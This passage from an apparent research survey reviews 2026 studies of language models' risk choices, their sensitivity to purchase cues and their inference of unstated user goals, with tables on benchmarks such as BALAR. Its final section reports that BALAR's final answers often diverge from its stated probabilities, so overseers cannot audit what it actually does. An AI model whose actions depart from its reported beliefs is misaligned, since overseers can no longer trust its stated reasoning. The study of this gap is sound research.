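Several studies from 2026 examine how language models make their own choices. Those choices are poor evidence of what a model expects from people. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked models to choose and when they asked them to predict people's choices, but another model might calculate expected values when it chooses and correctly predict that most people won't.

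Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models which reason before answering choose more consistently and come closer to maximising expected value. They fitted detailed models of choice mainly to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With reasoning switched on, it took probabilities almost exactly at face value and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it never gambled when one sentence in the prompt told it to act out even mild fear, so it is hard to attribute its attitude to risk to the model itself.

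Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Each prompt included "I need a" followed by the product, often after a cue about the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the more expensive product when the cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested a routine purchase. The researchers wanted to test a theory that such cues make people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. This second analysis excluded GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because the necessary data were not available for them. Larger models and models that reasoned first were not reliably less sensitive to the cues.

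Reasoning may matter more for gambles than for products because a gamble has an answer that a model can calculate. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide among older models. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about probabilities and forecasts, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten probability and forecast questions correctly, while Claude 3 Opus shared the typical human bias on four of the six preference questions.

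Some of the sensitivity that Sun and colleagues measured could be good interpretation. If a principal says they have earned a small reward and need some jam, an assistant that buys the better jar has probably understood them. This reward cue had the largest effect, raising the rate of more expensive choices by 248% over the matching routine cue. Paying with a gift card is weaker evidence of what somebody wants, and it raised the rate by only 36%. To distinguish interpretation from bias, a researcher would have to ask the same questions of the people the assistant is shopping for.

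### Models that list possible goals

Other researchers have language models write down what a person might mean, or test whether they can supply goals that a person left out. BALAR, the program that questions a user before answering, keeps explicit probabilities. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to list several readings of a request with an answer to each. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, test whether models can detect unstated goals in planning puzzles, and Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, do so with vague household requests. The four differ in what a person could want and in who decides what the person really wanted:

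| Work | Possible goals | Source of the prior | Who set the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echarghaoui and colleagues (BALAR) | Values that the model lists for each unclear point | The model's labels, which fixed weights turn into numbers | Writers of the test cases |
| Saparina and Lapata | Up to five readings that the model writes | Training on annotated answers, with no stated probabilities | Annotators and dataset builders |
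| Sikes and Sreedharan | Conditions that could hold at the end of the person's plan | The model's training, unstated | The researchers, who hid some goals at random |
| Hosseynzadeh and colleagues | Household goals from 25 templates | The model's training, unstated | The benchmark's designers |

Using the open model Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR chose the correct answer in 73.6% of 140 medical cases, compared with 83.6% for the same model when it could see the whole patient record. Echarghaoui and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results, but with settings chosen on separate cases, BALAR still beat the best rival method in four of six comparisons. The unknown in these tests was a diagnosis, a murderer or the solution to a puzzle, and another language model played the user. The results therefore show that BALAR asks useful questions, but are weaker evidence that it can work out what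 somebody wants.

Saparina and Lapata's method lets the user choose between possible readings of an ambiguous request. In one example, a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model writes out both readings and a database query for each. During training, the model's reward for an ambiguous request is the share of the annotated answers that its list covers. When a request has only one annotated answer, each extra reading lowers the reward, so a list of three answers with one correct receives 1/3. The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods, and human evaluators found that the readings made sense and explained the accompanying answers.

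The listed readings have no probabilities, but the training still contains an assumption about how often people are ambiguous. In the question-answering data, 741 of the 6,468 training examples (about 11%) were ambiguous. Because ambiguous examples are harder to learn from, Saparina and Lapata repeated them until they made up 75% of the training data. The penalty for extra readings helps keep the model from seeing ambiguity everywhere, and a user can ignore a reading they did not intend. An assistant that has to act on its own can't give the user a list to choose from, so it would still need a probability for each reading.

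Sikes and Sreedharan illustrate unstated goals with a chatbot whose user asks it to pay the rent. It pays immediately from the current account and incurs overdraft fees, but the user expected it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. Their test used 500 generated problems about stacking blocks, making snacks, delivering packages and running rovers and satellites. Each problem had two to six goals, and they randomly removed one to five of these from the robot's instructions. They also gave the simulated person false beliefs about the starting situation. They then gave the language model the remaining goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and asked it to name every original goal.

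None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. The best result without questions came from Qwen3.5-27B on the rover problems, where it found 75% of the hidden goals but gave a complete and correct list in only 52% of problems. On the satellite problems, its share of complete and correct lists fell to 12%. Asking questions raised this share from 13% to 42% for Gemma-4-26B on the block problems, but lowered it from 52% to 37% for Qwen on the rover problems. After asking, the models more often added goals that the person didn't have. With one wording of the prompt, the share of Qwen's answers containing such goals rose from 11% to 36%. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes listed all the goals and sometimes gave wrong information, so these results may not hold when models question real people.

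Removing goals at random also makes the test unlike most requests, because people tend to leave out what they think is obvious, such as not wanting to pay overdraft fees. Knowing what people take for granted doesn't help a model infer an arbitrary arrangement of blocks. The test therefore measures reasoning from a plan more than the quality of a model's prior over human goals.

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to testing priors. A simulated person does some household tasks and then makes a vague request. At the hardest of four levels, the request can't be interpreted without strong expectations about what people prefer. The researchers compared two ways of helping a model on 400 episodes. One had it reason explicitly about the person's goal, and the other added a story and a picture of each step, generated by other models from the same text. They found no significant difference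 between the two methods in any of 16 comparisons, with four models from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5. The choice of model and the difficulty of the request mattered more. One would expect this if the missing information is about the person, since a picture generated from the text adds nothing about them.

### Whether a stated belief can be audited

Of these systems, only BALAR gives probabilities that somebody could check, but checking them is hard because its "prior" already takes the request into account. The language model labels a possibility "likely" if the prompt states or strongly implies it, or if it is "the most natural assumption" in the context. An auditor can't tell from the label whether it is based on an estimate of what most people want or of what these words usually mean. "Natural" could also mean either common or proper, the two senses a designer most needs to distinguish.

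Echarghaoui and colleagues convert the model's labels into numbers using weights they chose as simple and reasonable: 0.8 for likely, 0.5 for neutral and 0.2 for unlikely. If the model labels deletion likely and archiving unlikely, and there are no other options, deletion has a prior probability of 0.80. Sharper weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make it 0.90, and flatter weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make it 0.60, even though the model's labels are the same. In the medical cases, the flatter weights lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 70.7%, which could be chance, and the sharper weights lowered it to 52.1%.

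The labels depend on which model supplies them. When GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-32B received the same inputs, they agreed on 55.5% of the labels for priors, though the resulting probabilities differed by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The list of unclear points also changed with the wording of the prompt. An auditor can see these disagreements and add a missing goal, even one that only a few unusual users have, which nobody can do with an ordinary assistant's unwritten assumptions. But to find out which label is right, the auditor needs a count of what principals wanted, because a second model may make the same errors as the first.

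Echarghaoui and colleagues checked BALAR's final probabilities against the correct answers and found them overconfident in the medical cases and underconfident in the detective cases. A correction that suits one kind of request could therefore make the probabilities worse for another.

An audit of stated probabilities is useful only if those probabilities affect what the system does. In BALAR they determine which question comes next, because the program calculates which answer would reduce its uncertainty most. This made a difference: in one medical test, accuracy was 68% with the calculated choice, 61% when the language model picked the question and 52% when the program picked at random. The link is looser at the end. A language model receives the conversation and the most probable combination of values, without their probabilities, and writes the final answer. Its answers were often not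 the ones that the stated belief favoured:

| Test and model | Correct if BALAR gave its most probable answer | Correct answers actually given |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-32B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Medical, QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Detective, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Detective, QwQ-32B | 58.0% | 51.0% |

The difference between the percentages means that Qwen2.5-32B must have given an answer other than the most probable one under its stated beliefs in at least 15 of the 140 medical cases and 16 of the 100 detective cases. These departures raised its accuracy in the medical cases but lowered it in the detective cases. In both sets, someone who approved the system based on its stated beliefs would have approved something other than what it did. A more direct test would keep the conversation fixed, change only the stated belief, and check whether the final answer changes. Designers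 could also remove the mismatch between beliefs and answers by having the program choose the answer from its probabilities, as CLIPS chooses its actions. For Qwen2.5-32B, that would have lowered accuracy in the medical cases by about 11 percentage points.
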